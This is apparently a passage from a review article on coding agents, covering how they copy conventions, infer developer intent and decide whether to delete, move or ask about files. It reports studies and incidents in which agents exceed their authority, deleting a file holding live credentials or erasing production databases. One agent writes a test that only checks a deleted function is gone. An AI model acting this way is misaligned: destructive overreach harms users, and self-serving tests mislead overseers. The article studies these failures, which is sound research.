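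| Files using the alternative form | Trials in which agents used it |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One of the three task files | 21% |
| Two of the three task files | 49% |
| All three task files | 96% |
| All three project files, but no task files | 4% |

The new code also dealt with tasks, so the task files were the most similar to it. When Sonnet 4.6 had to choose an identifier format and some project files used text, it followed the task files every time. The agents had not simply overlooked the other files. In these trials, the files that used text were always in Sonnet 4.6's context, and it explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of 45 transcripts.

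Even among the task files, where an example appeared could matter more than how many examples there were. For one naming detail, a single example in the file that lists tasks led Sonnet 4.6 to use the alternative in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in the other two task files never did. Listing tasks may be the job most like fetching one, but the study doesn't establish why that file had so much influence.

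The prompts in these trials asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many projects ask human contributors to do. The agents' behavior in the 359 trials therefore reflects that instruction as well as the influence of the code. But the instruction alone can't explain why they took their conventions from the task files and mostly disregarded the project files, since both were existing code.

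The researchers also tested the agents on four real open-source programs, after rewriting the relevant parts to set up each pattern. The agents followed nearby code in all 945 error-handling trials that they completed successfully and the researchers could classify. By default, the agents don't wrap a response in an extra layer of labelling, and when nearby code did, they followed it in only 148 of 210 trials (70%). Sonnet 4.6 never used the wrapper in 30 such trials on one program written in Go.

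In the last part of the study, the researchers made all six files in their own program use a different form from the one they wanted, then tried different ways of asking for the form they wanted, using two agents and two of the details. A trial succeeded if the new code worked and used the requested form.

| What the agent received | Successful trials out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 |
| An example of the requested form | 38 |
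| A written rule that took priority over existing code | 59 |
| Both the rule and the example | 60 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time. Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 8 of 15 trials for the response wrapper and in none for text identifiers. Zhu and colleagues interpret an example as another precedent competing with those in the code, whereas a rule determines which precedent the agent should follow. The rule worked equally well in the instruction file that agents load when they start work. In the open-source programs, a rule in that file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

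### Knowing why a pattern exists

The study measured which patterns agents copy but did not test whether they can identify why a pattern is there. The researchers had rewritten the files for the experiment, so the patterns had no other purpose. Copying them did no harm because the tests accepted either form.

An agent that copies nearby code will use numbers for the customer identifiers described earlier, whether another system needs numbers or they were only a default. If they were only a default, copying them can damage new data. To test whether agents can tell the difference, researchers would need programs with the same pattern but different reasons for it, including some reasons that no longer apply. They could then see whether the agents looked for the reason before copying.

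Copying also makes a pattern look better supported than it is. If one programmer chose numbers and an agent copied that choice into ten more files, the next agent will find eleven files that agree, though they reflect only one decision.

*BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents can recover intentions. Some agents built a small database or web framework from a specification. A second group saw only the resulting code and answered multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and design the specification required. For programs that compiled, the second group answered 96.7% of the questions correctly.

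However, agents that saw the questions but no code still got 97.2% right. The specifications mostly required what a competent engineer would expect, so general knowledge was enough to answer. Lin therefore treats accuracy as a preliminary check and compares programs by how much of the code an agent has to read to find the answers. Unusual choices would better test whether agents can read intentions from code, just as a cracked cup that its owner treasures would test a robot better than one that anyone would throw away.

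Roychoudhury (2025), in *Agentic AI for Software*, argues that working out what developers intended is the core difficulty of software engineering. He describes AutoCodeRover, an agent that starts from the parts of a program named in a bug report and searches related code to infer how the program should behave. This helps the agent find where the program fails, but it doesn't explain why someone chose one of two forms that work equally well.

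### Mistaking something useful for a leftover

The opposite risk is that an agent removes something people still need. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to clean up a folder with five files. Two were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, ".env.old", had the name of a leftover but held the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted that file, and in one run Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. A cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

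This was one of 500 scenarios in which an ordinary request could lead an agent to do more than the user had authorised. Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt included a statement of what the user had and hadn't agreed to, but it did so in 17.1% of trials when the researchers removed only that statement.

Qu and colleagues also cite two real incidents. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, during a migration, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS and a backup on the same storage volume. Both cases show how much damage an agent can do. But Qu and colleagues don't say why either agent deleted the data, so neither case is evidence that an agent mistook live data for a leftover.

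Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, tested whether agents can recognise real leftovers. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 popular Python projects and put it back into the current versions, where it made some tests fail. The agents had to find and remove it without breaking anything else. The developers' original deletions provided a record of what people had chosen, which most scenes lack.

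The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23% of the 200 tasks. It removed 76% of the obsolete lines on average, but a task counted as solved only if every test passed. Each task involved about 257 obsolete lines spread over 16 files, so missing one connection could fail the task.

The agents wrongly kept some code and wrongly deleted other code. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an old function that the developers had removed and wrote more code to support it. In another, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the program still needed, then wrote its own test, which passed because it checked only that the function was gone. Across all seven models, 115 of 1,400 runs broke something that had worked before.

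*Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) found similar errors when agents had the narrower task of removing code that records what a program is doing. The agents selected only 52% to 66% of the pieces that developers had removed, and they often removed pieces that developers had kept.

### Asking, moving and leaving alone

An agent that isn't sure whether something is a leftover doesn't have to choose between keeping and deleting it. It can also ask the owner or move the thing somewhere safe. In an invented example, clearing away a useless file is worth 1 to its owner. Deleting a file the owner needs costs 1,000. If the agent moves a needed file to a holding folder instead, finding it and putting it back costs 20. Asking takes up the owner's time, which costs 0.5, and the owner always answers correctly. The average result depends on how probable it is that the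 owner needs the file:

| Response | 1% probability | 5% probability | 60% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | −9.01 | −49.05 | −599.60 |
| Move it to a holding folder | 0.79 | −0.05 | −11.60 |
| Ask, then delete it if useless | 0.49 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is a 1% chance that the file has to stay where it is, the agent should move it. At 5% it should ask first, and at 60% it should leave the file alone, because the chance of being able to tidy it away doesn't justify interrupting the user. If the agent could ask about ten files in one message, there would be less interruption per file, and asking would be the best choice more often.

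Some evidence suggests that asking prevents harm. Qu and colleagues compared OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask whether it should continue, with three more permissive ones. Agents exceeded their authority in 0.2% to 4.5% of trials in OpenHands and in 5.4% to 27.7% in the others. The model alone doesn't explain the gap, because Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework. But the frameworks differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The rates also don't measure how much the interruptions burden users, and people who get too many questions may start to approve everything without reading.

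To reduce this burden, Thea asks only when its observations and stored knowledge don't settle the matter, and it stores the answers so it doesn't have to ask again. This saves time until an answer goes out of date. For example, someone who told the robot last year to keep every cardboard box may have been planning to move house and may no longer need the boxes.

A wrong guess does less harm if the action can be undone. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of code, makes many deletions easy to undo. But projects usually keep files with passwords out of version control, so it may not protect a file like ".env.old". A backup doesn't help if the same mistake destroys it, as happened at PocketOS. The agent also has to plan how to undo its changes, and the agents in *Implicit Intelligence* often failed to do this for temporary ones. Moving a file instead of deleting it can still cause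 problems, because a program may expect to find the file where it was, and holding folders eventually fill up.

Physical actions are harder to reverse. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot has no undo command, so Thea runs safety checks before it moves. A household robot could still choose the more reversible of two actions. For example, it could put the juice bottle in a box beside the desk for a week before throwing it away, though the owner would have to put up with the box.

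Agents don't always leave things alone when they should. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. The agents should have left the code as it was, but they proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug before changing anything helped somewhat. However, when a bug was only partly fixed, agents given this instruction tended to leave the code alone even though it still needed work.

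Caution had a similar drawback in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. When they asked three models to repair the program but didn't mention old code, on a subset of 40 tasks, the share of obsolete lines that the models removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. An agent that never touches old code won't delete anything useful, but it also leaves the faults that old code causes. Penalties for side effects involve the same trade-off.

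### Looking up the reason and writing it down

Software often comes with evidence that a room lacks. A project's history can show who added a line, when, and what else they changed alongside it, and a comment may explain why. Yuan and colleagues removed the history from their test projects and gave every file the same timestamp, so their results show how agents perform without these clues. With the original history, an agent might have found the change in which a developer deleted the old code.

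Reading more code does not replace this kind of record. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 293 steps per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 34, yet DeepSeek solved slightly fewer tasks. When the researchers named the files that contained old code, only some models improved. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the smaller set rose from 15% to 27.5%, while DeepSeek's fell by one task, from 20% to 17.5%.

History can also mislead an agent that doesn't know how a project's authors use it. In *Who is scientific code for?*, O'Brien (2026) describes watching four people who write scientific software with AI agents. Each recorded the reasons for their choices in a different place:

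- One let the agent write anything on her or his own computer, but typed the message for each accepted version personally, like an entry in a lab notebook.
- The second let the agent write those messages. To recall past decisions, he looked at the changes he had merged into the main version.
- Another kept written specifications beside the code and reviewed those instead of the code.
- The last didn't use version control for code. He relied on old chat logs, and left the agent's comments in the program for future agents without reading them himself.

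A detailed comment in the last project would look like a record of what the scientist wanted, but he might never have seen it. In the second project, an agent that trusted the messages would be relying on another agent's account. O'Brien expects these private conventions to make collaboration harder, though she has no direct evidence yet. She suggests that teams agree on which records are for people and which are only for agents. Such an agreement takes time to set up, and everyone has to keep to it.

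Written instructions have the strongest experimental support of these responses. A rule changed what agents copied in 59 of 60 trials, and a statement of what the user had agreed to stopped Claude Code from exceeding its authority. But neither experiment tested the effect of recording the reasons for an instruction. The rule specified which form to use and that it took priority. It included no reason for wanting that form.

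An agent that knows the reason for a rule can tell when the rule no longer applies. For example, if a comment reads "use numbers for identifiers, because the billing system sorts by them", the agent can check whether the billing system still does. Without the reason, it can only follow the rule or ignore it. Zhu and colleagues recommend recording both the reasons for a choice and its priority over others. Somebody has to write these notes and keep them up to date, and the benefit may be limited. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which instruction files changed how agents behaved without generally making them more successful at their tasks.

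Agents could write some of these notes themselves, which would save people time. But if an agent guesses why a database uses numbers and records the guess as a fact, later agents may protect the numbers for a reason nobody ever had. A note would be safer if it included its author and whether a person had confirmed the reason.
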